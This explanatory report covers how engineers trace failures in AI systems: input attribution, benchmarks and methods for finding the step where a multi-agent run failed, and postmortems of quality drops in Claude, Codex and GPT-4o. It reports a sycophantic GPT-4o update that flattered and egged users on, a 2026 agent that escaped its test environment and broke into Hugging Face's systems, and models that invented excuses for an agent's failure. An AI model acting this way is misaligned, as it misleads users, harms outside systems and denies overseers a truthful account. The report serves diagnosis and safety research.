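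Agreement between replays is therefore not enough, and a team should compare an unaltered replay with the original run before changing anything. The experiment used a fixed set of actions and no language model, and every run ended with the same result. It shows that replays can go wrong unnoticed, but not how often this would lead to a wrong diagnosis. The risk is probably greater for an AI agent that takes dozens of steps, because an early difference can change everything that follows.

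A customer of a commercial language-model service usually can't recreate the hardware or batch used for the original request, but can still run the original and altered requests many times and compare their failure rates, as with random sampling. Alternating between the two requests helps ensure that a busy period on the server affects both equally.

### What input-attribution scores measure

Replaying a request with every possible change is slow, so engineers often score each part of the input by its influence on the output instead. One popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values. It takes the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output, and divides this difference among the features.

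A feature's high score does not mean that changing the feature would have prevented the failure. Suppose the scores for the customer with two wrong records compare her with a correct record. Her listening hours get 0.40 and her payment type 0.35, which together account for the model's output being 0.95 instead of 0.20. The hours have the higher score, but correcting them alone would leave the output above the threshold.

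The scores can also mislead when only one feature matters. Suppose a model uses only listening hours, its average risk score is 0.20, and a customer who listened for 20 hours gets 0.50. SHAP gives the hours a score of 0.30, because it assigns the whole difference to the only feature. If the correct figure was 22 hours, correcting it could raise or lower the risk score, depending on how the model treats values near 20, but the SHAP score for the original 20 hours would be 0.30 either way.

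Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for methods that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the whole difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and the method must be linear, meaning roughly that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, meet both conditions. For models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing at questions about how the model behaves, including how its output would respond to changes in a feature. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still work well for a particular model, but someone would have to check that by another method. Bilodeau and colleagues find that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can do better,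 once the question is clearly defined.

Attribution scores are still useful for deciding what to test first, as in Meta's search for corrupted features. An attribution method would probably rank the near-zero listening figure first for the loyal customer who spent three weeks travelling. An engineer can then test that figure by putting her usual 20 hours into the stored record and running the same model again. If her risk score falls below the threshold, the low figure was a but-for cause of the wrong prediction. The rerun would give the same result even if she had played music every day and a failed join had lost the records, so the engineer also has to check whether the join found a match for her.

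## Which step made an AI agent's run fail?

A failed run by an AI agent is harder to examine than a single wrong prediction, because the agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It might search the web, run code, read the result and decide what to do next. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles, such as planning, searching and checking, pass messages to one another. The run succeeds or fails as a whole, and any of dozens of steps could have caused a failure.

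A full trace of a run records which agent acted at each step, the text it received and wrote, and any tool requests it made, with the replies. It also includes facts about the whole run, such as the task, each agent's instructions and the system's code. Engineers can collect most of this with a small program that copies every request and response passing between the agents and the language model.

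An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it failed, but an agent can carry on after a mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *DeFA*, in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and counted the film in the row below instead. Because of that mistake, the answer given at step 19 was five films instead of six.

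### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. This applies the but-for test to each step in turn:

decisive step = min {*i* : the run succeeds if step *i* is corrected}

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return, the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

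decisive step = min {*t* : every possible continuation after step *t* fails}

The two definitions can pick different steps in the same run. Suppose a customer who bought a laptop on 3 March asks the shop's AI agents for the last day to return it. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the right answer is 2 April.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the purchase date and the returns policy |
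| 2 | Searcher | Finds the purchase date, 3 March |
| 3 | Searcher | Opens the policy and misreads 30 days as 60 |
| 4 | Calculator | Adds 60 days and gets 2 May |
| 5 | Checker | Is supposed to compare every figure with its source, but approves 2 May |
| 6 | Writer | Tells the customer that the deadline is 2 May |

The earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed is at step 3. The arithmetic in step 4 was correct but used a wrong number. Step 5 is the point of no return, because the run could still have recovered until the checker approved the date.

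Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't quite give this result by itself. The writer might have happened to reread the policy at step 6, and because language models generate text partly at random, some successful continuation nearly always remains possible until the answer is sent. They therefore add a rule based on roles: if a later agent has the job of catching an error, they attribute the failure to the step where that agent misses it.

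An engineer would probably want to know about both steps, because they suggest different repairs. Step 3 suggests changing how the searcher reads documents, and step 5 suggests improving the checker, which might also catch other agents' mistakes.

The first definition has the same difficulty with two independent faults as the but-for test. If the searcher had also got the purchase date wrong, the decisive step would be the checker's, and if the team had no checker, there would be no decisive step.

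### How often language models find the step

People are slow at reading traces, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Software assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs. The other 58 came from a hand-built system and are mostly longer, with up to 130 steps.

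The researchers tested three ways of using a model to find the error. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found the decisive error, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent responsible, with 53.5% correct. Going step by step was best for identifying the step, with 14.2% correct.

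Random guessing would find the step that caused the failure in 19.1% of the short runs and 4.2% of the long ones, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). In the same paper, the three original methods score 16% to 18% on the short runs, which is no better than guessing, and 5% to 7% on the long ones.

The methods gave better results when Zhang and colleagues combined the answers from many runs. Mistakes about individual runs can partly cancel out in a total, so a tool that a team couldn't trust to explain any particular failure might still show which agent fails most often.

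Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on the same benchmark in October 2026.

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
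| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The test sets were small. The percentages all fit 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the best scores for finding the step are 33 out of 63 and 11 out of 28. The 95% intervals are about 40% to 64% for the short runs and 24% to 58% for the long ones. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by only one run on the long runs, so the table doesn't reliably show which model is best. The improvement since 2025 is too large to be chance, but even the best model missed the step in nearly half of the short runs and most of the long ones.

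### What the models' activations contain

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models that name the wrong step have the right one in their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Reading activations requires access to the network, so they used seven small open models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

They recorded a list of activations *x* at the end of each step in a log and trained a probe, a simple formula that turns the list into a score:

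*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

Training on labelled runs sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that failing steps tend to score high. On a new run, the probe picks the step with the highest score. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the probe found the failing step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best method of asking the model directly. On long runs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. Zheng and colleagues call this difference the "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

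That name may be too strong. Unlike the model answering questions, the probe learned from labelled examples, so it could have picked up patterns specific to this benchmark. For instance, the decisive steps in the hand-built system's runs cluster near the start, so a probe might learn to favour early steps without detecting any error.

A further experiment partly answers this objection. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier text it draws on at each point. Using labelled runs, Zheng and colleagues found up to five heads that most often focused on the failing step, and up to five others that most influenced the answer. On new runs, they took the step that most heads in the first group focused on and added a signal for it to the second group. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on short runs, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on long ones.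 Choosing a few heads is less likely than training a probe to pick up patterns specific to a benchmark, so the result suggests that the model contained some of the information but didn't use it.

It is unknown whether commercial models have a similar gap. When asked directly, the best of them find the step more often than any probe of the small models did.

### What fuller traces and reruns add

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. In the refund example, the log would show that the searcher reported 60 days at step 3, but not the document it read. If the document was out of date and said 60 days, the searcher made no mistake and the fault lies with whoever maintains the policy. Chen and colleagues estimate that engineers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from outputs alone.

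Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, came out in April 2026 and contains full traces of 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems, including one that fixes software bugs. They compared how well a tool based on the language model GPT-4o could attribute the failures when given different amounts of information.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
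| Outputs and inputs, without facts about the whole run | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and facts about the whole run, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and reruns | 67% | 33% |

The inputs matter more than the general facts for finding the step, but the tool did best with both. Missing information hurts the search for the step more than the search for the agent. An agent's role is often a good clue to whether it was responsible, but picking one of its many steps depends on knowing exactly what it had been told at the time.

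For these figures, the tool was also given the right answer to the task or told which software tests failed. Without that help, it found the step in 26% of cases from the full trace and 28% with reruns. These results are closer to what a team running a live agent would face, since many of its tasks will have no known right answer.

The reruns work as follows:

1. The tool reads the trace and proposes up to three suspect steps, with a reason for each and a description of what the agent should have produced.
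2. It replays the run as far as a suspect step and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake.
3. It watches the next three steps to see whether the agent now behaves as expected or the same problem returns.

The replay stops after three steps because longer replays add random variation, and because many of the failures came from the system's design, so the run might have failed later even after a good correction. But three steps can't show that the correction would have saved the run, so the replay doesn't fully test either definition of the decisive step. Reruns helped the tool find that step in only about six more of the 220 failures, which could easily be chance.

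Errors near the start of a run can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, the hand-built system that also supplied the long runs in Who&When, the tool found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. The other two systems did not show this pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no obvious trouble until later work based on it fails, while late mistakes often leave clear signs, such as figures that don't match a web page.

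### When experts choose different steps

All of these scores count an answer as right if it matches the experts' label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a single right label exists. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, appeared in March 2026 and contains 289 runs. Three experts read every run and flagged any steps they thought had contributed to the failure. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a run of the hand-built system and about 14 minutes on a shorter run of an automatically assembled system.

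Of the steps that anyone flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. Disagreement between a pair of experts reached about 60%. Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas about how to do the task. One expert might count it as an error when the agents start by writing code instead of searching the web, while another accepts either approach.

TraceElephant's three annotators seem to have agreed more. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement *D*ₑ that would be expected by chance:

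α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Before the annotators discussed their answers, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. If any two different steps count as a complete disagreement, 0.64 means that two annotators picked the same step roughly two-thirds of the time. According to the paper, the runs were divided among the annotators in this round, so it is unclear how many runs had more than one annotator.

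The two sets of figures measure different things. TraceElephant's annotators picked one step per run under a shared definition, whereas MP-Bench's experts could flag any number of steps and were deliberately given no guidance on what a correct run looks like. Suppose three experts read the refund run and all flag step 3. One also flags the calculator for not questioning the 60 days, another flags the checker, and the third flags the writer. Only one of the four flagged steps is then unanimous, and the other three (75%) have a single supporter each, even though all three experts agree about the original mistake.

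MP-Bench therefore doesn't show that people who share a definition would disagree about the decisive step in 60% of runs. But agreement was still far from perfect (an alpha of 0.64), even with a shared definition and experienced annotators. Many failures, though not all, probably have a single right answer, and a tool that misses the official label may sometimes have chosen a step another expert would have picked.

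In and colleagues go further and argue that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because of how the benchmarks were designed, not because the models were weak. They asked each model about every run three times, ranked the steps by how often it flagged them, and compared this with the experts' ranking. A score of 1 means that the model ranked the steps flagged by the most experts at the top, in the right order. On the automatically assembled systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 and random ranking scored 0.31. On the hand-built system, Claude scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13.

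The models clearly did better than chance. This score gives partial credit for a nearly correct ranking, so it isn't comparable with the percentage of decisive steps found. A score of 0.44 on the longer runs is also low enough that the model could have made many real mistakes.

Researchers can also deal with doubtful labels by creating failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 such failures. Its creators took successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept only those that then failed. The planted error passes the but-for test because the run had succeeded without it.

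Models find the step that made a run fail far more often in Who&When Pro than in the original Who&When. When Deng and colleagues had the language model GLM-5.2 read each log in one go, it found the step in 69.7% of a sample of runs from Who&When Pro and 17.9% of the runs in the original. Clearer labels may account for part of the difference. The new runs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps, and a planted error may stand out more than one an agent made by itself.

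### Following an error through the run

One mistake can cause several visible defects. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a planning error that leads to four defects in an agent's work. An engineer who repaired only those defects would leave the faulty planning in place. Two methods published in October 2026 try to avoid this by tracing how information passes from step to step.

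DeFA, a method by Deng and colleagues, first uses a language model to work out which earlier results each step used. It then looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements and follows their effects forward, noting whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the error. Finally, the language model compares the suspected steps and judges which correction would have made the run succeed. In the film example, DeFA links the table at step 12 to the comparison at step 16 and the answer at step 19. It picks step 16 because the comparison left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table.

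With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the step that made the run fail in 52.7% of the 184 runs in Who&When, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods. With two other language models, its lead was 7.6 and 9.8 percentage points. The links between steps seem to matter, because accuracy fell by 12.5 points to 40.2% when the researchers removed the links that show how errors spread but kept the same list of suspects. DeFA is less accurate on long runs, and found the step in only 17.2% of those with 33 or more steps.

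Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts from the wrong answer and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information. It separates the original error from later steps that only passed it on. It also looks for loops, in which agents repeat the same failed action, and picks the step that started the loop. With GPT-4o, the method found the step that caused the failure in 50.0% of short runs, 4.4 percentage points more than the best earlier result. On long runs it reached 32.8%, a gain of 3.45 points, but that is only two more of the 58 runs. Without the search for loops, accuracy on short runs was 33.3%.

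Both methods use a language model to judge whether each correction would have prevented the failure, without rerunning anything, so their answers to the but-for test are informed guesses. These guesses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to a system that rewrites an agent's instructions based on its successes and failures. In four tests with spreadsheet tasks, the share of tasks the agents solved was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's original method of analysing failures.

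### Very long traces

Some agents now produce traces too long for a model to read closely in one pass. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failures whose traces had a median length of 286,000 tokens, over a hundred times longer than the typical short run in Who&When. They found that models tend to settle on a plausible cause before reading all the relevant evidence. So after the model's first diagnosis, they told it three times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet examined.

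This raised the F1 score of Opus 4.8 from 0.471 to 0.608. Asking the model to reconsider without looking further raised it only to 0.479. With GPT-5.5, both kinds of request raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569. On the short runs in Who&When, where the model had already read nearly everything, the extra requests lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 51.6% to 43.7%, apparently because repeated challenges led it to abandon correct answers.

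Human investigators also need several passes through a long record. In 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Raj and colleagues report that investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what had happened, and found evidence on each pass that they had previously missed.

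Even someone who reads the whole trace may not find the real cause. Many commercial models don't show all of their reasoning, so the mistake may have happened in text missing from the trace, and the earliest visible error may only be its consequence.

The cause may also lie outside the agent's decisions. Raj and colleagues distinguish faults in the model from faults in the harness (the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools), the environment the agent works in, and the grader that decides whether the agent succeeded. Jarmak, reviewing research and engineering practice, concludes that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

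Deciding whether the agent or the task was at fault is easier than finding the exact step. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a language model that could run code and tests reached near-human agreement on this question, scoring 0.833, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weaker models too often blamed the task and made up plausible excuses for the agent. An engineer who believed them would rewrite a sound test and leave the agent's mistake uncorrected.

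## How were drops in the quality of language-model services traced?

Companies that offer language models to millions of people have test scores, usage figures and records of individual requests. Even so, users noticed several drops in quality during 2025 and 2026 before the companies could measure them. Most of the evidence about these cases comes from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check it against internal records.

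### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the complaints looked at first like normal variation in feedback. When they became more frequent and persistent in late August, the company investigated and found three separate bugs in the software that runs the model.

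| Bug | Effect | Start | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared | 25–26 August | 4–12 September |

The misrouting sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, which would accept inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this happened to 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers raised the share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. In the earlier sample-size calculation, which used these two shares, the fault is far harder to detect at 0.8% than at 16%.

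A fault in a small share of requests can still affect many people. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouting (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ = 0.30). The real pattern was more uneven, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some people had long runs of bad answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

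Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the change to the servers' workload, but the engineers did not connect the two at first because the change seemed routine. The company later decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems to catch errors like the misrouting, which suggests that its regular tests had not gone through the same routing as customers' requests.

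The compiler bug was especially hard to trace. To choose each token, the software first picks out the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on Google's TPU chips the most probable token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced this to rounding, since parts of the calculation that should have agreed on the top token used different precision. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed another fault. The fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

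The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could make the fault appear or disappear. Engineers isolated it in a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. They confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and they undid the change for Claude Opus 3 as well because of complaints that matched the bug. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution, so nobody knows whether it contributed to that model's bad answers.

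### Conversations that engineers could not read

Anthropic's rules limit when its engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept the engineers from examining the failing conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The conversations they could read came from people who had noticed something wrong and reported it. These reports probably overrepresent glaring failures, such as Thai characters in an English answer, relative to answers that were only slightly worse than usual.

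A feedback command avoids the problem by letting users submit a conversation themselves. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI relied on one when users complained about its programming agent, Codex, after a new model launched in September 2025. Neither the staff's own use nor the main product figures showed a decline. The team changed the command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

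The team found no single large fault. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. A bug in how the software restricted the choice of tokens made Codex switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also did worse after summarising a long conversation several times to save space, and a growing share of sessions involved such summaries. Changes in how people used the product may therefore explain part of the decline.

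This investigation missed at least one fault, which a user later traced. A Codex release of 1 October 2025 included a security routine that deleted settings that other programs use to find fast mathematical software. When Codex ran a user's calculation, the program used slower software without warning. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes how Fitch compared the settings inside and outside Codex and timed the same calculation with the fault (2.71 seconds) and without it (0.239 seconds). OpenAI merged a fix the day after Fitch reported this in January 2026, and thanked Fitch in the release notes.

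The routine ran before any logging began, so no trace could have recorded it. Average speed did not help either. Tibo had reported that response times were improving overall, but a few people with unusual set-ups could still have had severe slowdowns. Fitch also mentions slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics processors, but gives no timings for them.

### Three changes to Claude Code

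Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes them to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | What exposed the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, so Claude reasoned less | 4 March to 7 April | Users' complaints |
| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users' complaints |
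| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Tests with lines of the instructions removed |

Anthropic lowered Claude's default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Summary figures from its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic kept the lower default until users said they preferred better answers by default. Quality probably fell more for people with difficult tasks than it did on average.

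The second change was meant to save time and money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for its previous edits remain available to it. The new software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the session resumed, but it did so again at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also meant that the servers could not reuse stored text and had to process more of each conversation again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

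The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test could trigger the fault only if it included an hour's break. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on the company's internal version, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later had two models review the code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

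The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. Weeks of testing before release had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from Claude's standing instructions to measure the effect of each. On one test, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits.

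Reading failed sessions would probably not have revealed a loss this small, because most of the failures would have happened anyway. The engineers had to compare average performance over many tasks with and without the instruction to detect it. Anthropic doesn't state how many tasks the test contained or how precise the 3% figure is. When several lines are checked on several tests, some drops will appear by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed matching drops.

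### Blaming an event that happened at the same time

On 2 April 2026, before Anthropic had found the caching fault, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed a public complaint that Claude Code could no longer do complex engineering. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the complaint soon spread widely. It relied on *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis of 6,852 sessions. The engineer Ben Vanik provided the logs, and Claude wrote the text of the analysis.

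The analysis linked the decline to a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning. Between 5 and 12 March, the share of reasoning hidden from the logs rose from 1.5% to 100%. It passed half on 8 March, the day of a separate report that quality had dropped. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* repeated the claim that the decline was strongly correlated with the change. But other figures in the analysis show that most of the decline came before the change.

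| Period in 2026 | Reasoning hidden | Typical length of reasoning | Files read per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 30 January to about 10 February | None | 2,200 characters | 6.6 |
| From mid-February to 7 March | None until 5 March, then up to 25% | 560–720 characters | 2.8 |
| From 8 March | 58%, rising to 100% | About 600 characters | 2.0 |

The number of files Claude read for each edit, a rough sign of how carefully it worked, fell by 4.6, with 3.8 of that drop (83%) coming before 8 March. It had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the display change began. Reasoning had also shrunk by two-thirds before the change and did not shrink further afterwards. Vanik's analysis acknowledges the earlier decline and treats the display change as hiding it from users rather than causing it.

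The reasoning lengths are estimates. Each block of reasoning has a code attached, called a signature, which remained in the logs after the text disappeared. In 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the correlation between signature length and reasoning length was 0.971. The later estimates assume that this relation didn't change.

Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, replied for Anthropic that the display change hid reasoning without reducing it. He suggested that Claude had found no reasoning in the stored logs and wrongly concluded that none had occurred. He also named two changes that could have mattered. On 9 February, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, a setting that let the model decide how long to reason. In early March, it lowered the default effort.

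The February date fits the logs better, but it is also only a match in time. Vanik wrote in the same discussion that reasoning had been short for a month even with adaptive thinking off and effort set to the maximum. None of the three changes in Anthropic's later postmortem began before 4 March, so they can't explain the February decline either, and its cause remains unclear.

Vanik's own work also changed. He ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March, so each session probably got less of his attention. The logs contain 1,498 requests to Claude in February and 119,341 in March. Each prompt should need at least one request, but he typed 5,608 prompts in February, so the logs are probably incomplete.

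Some of the most striking figures are weak evidence. A script that caught Claude giving up early or avoiding responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik built the script in response to such incidents, and according to the analysis it wasn't needed earlier, so it may not have fired before then only because it wasn't running. Another claim in the analysis, inferred from hourly figures, is that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. After the display change, the typical signature length in the highest hour was 8.8 times that in the lowest, compared with 2.6 times before the change. But the highest hour had only 13 blocks of reasoning and the next highest had 50. Without those two hours, the ratio after the change is also 2.6.

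Users could switch the summaries of Claude's reasoning back on, so someone could have tested the effect of the display change by running the same tasks repeatedly with the summaries on and off and comparing how many files Claude read before editing. Neither the analysis nor Cherny's reply includes such a comparison. The postmortem describes a change that suppressed the caching fault. If that was the display change, then the change users blamed also protected many of them from the fault, an effect Cherny's reply didn't mention.

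Cherny also asked users for identifiers so that engineers could look up individual sessions. He read five transcripts from one user and ruled out the lower default as the cause, because every request had used high effort. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested turning off adaptive thinking as a temporary fix.

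One user found that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts still got poor answers. Because the five transcripts were chosen for their failures, engineers would also need to know how often Claude skips reasoning and still gets the answer right to find out whether skipping it makes errors more common.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered people and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before launch.

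| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, mainly in tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI went ahead with the update because users responded favourably in the trial. The trial measured their response partly by counting clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update had also added such clicks to the signals used to reward the model in training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that counts approval, so the trial was poorly suited to catching this failure.

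The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. It published no measurements of sycophancy before and after, so outsiders can't judge how much the problem grew or how completely the reversal fixed it.

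Going back to the old version removes the whole update, so it doesn't show which part was responsible. In its early assessment, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The new reward for thumbs-up clicks may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The model's memory of past conversations also made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. To confirm any of these explanations, the company would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes and compare them.

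When OpenAI's account appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated tests and user trials outweigh the experts' impressions. OpenAI also called the launch the wrong decision. But it doesn't report how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well, so the false-alarm rate of such impressions is unknown. OpenAI could usefully have collected examples of what felt wrong and built a test from them. After the reversal, it began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to let experts' concerns block a launch even when the figures look good.

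### What complaints can show

Users' reports exposed faults that the companies' measurements had missed, but a rise in complaints doesn't prove that a model has got worse. A growing service gets more complaints even if its quality stays the same, and a widely shared post can prompt more people to complain. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes another possible cause, that people get used to what once impressed them and begin to notice flaws that were always there.

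Figures from outside a company don't necessarily show whether a model has got worse. In April 2026, a group that tests models for made-up answers announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. VentureBeat reports that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the score had fallen by only about 2 points on the tasks that both runs shared, and that most of this drop seemed to come from a single result.

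In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports conflicting measurements from two security companies. One measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. The other found security flaws in 52% of Opus 4.7's coding tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. The companies measured different things, and the second compared models, so its figures could miss a fault in the software around them.

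A complaint is most useful when engineers can connect it to a particular request. A complaint like "Claude feels worse" could have many causes, but a session identifier can lead engineers to the settings, software version and server involved. Anthropic said that people who sent in sessions or posted reproducible examples made the 2026 repairs possible. Engineers still have to find the same fault in other sessions to learn how many people it affects.

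### Why users doubted the explanations

Some users felt that Anthropic had blamed them for its own faults. Fortune (2026) reported that, before the April postmortem, Cherny had rejected claims that the company had deliberately weakened Claude or changed the default effort without telling people. Claude Code had shown a notice about the change in default effort, but one user in the forum discussion had missed it and lost about a day to poor work. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, welcomed the postmortem but noted that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

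Others suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has repeatedly denied degrading its models for that reason. The published evidence can't establish the motive, because lower effort both shortens waits and uses less computing power.

Anthropic later admitted that it had secretly restricted some answers, though for a different reason. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*, a Russian news report from November 2026, describes hidden safeguards in Fable 5 during the model's first two days that June. They applied to requests about developing advanced language models, and users got no warning. Anthropic estimated that they affected about 0.03% of traffic. A change that small would hardly move a weekly average, and affected users would have had little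 reason to suspect anything more than a poor answer. The company ended the practice on 10 June and now shows a message when it blocks a request.

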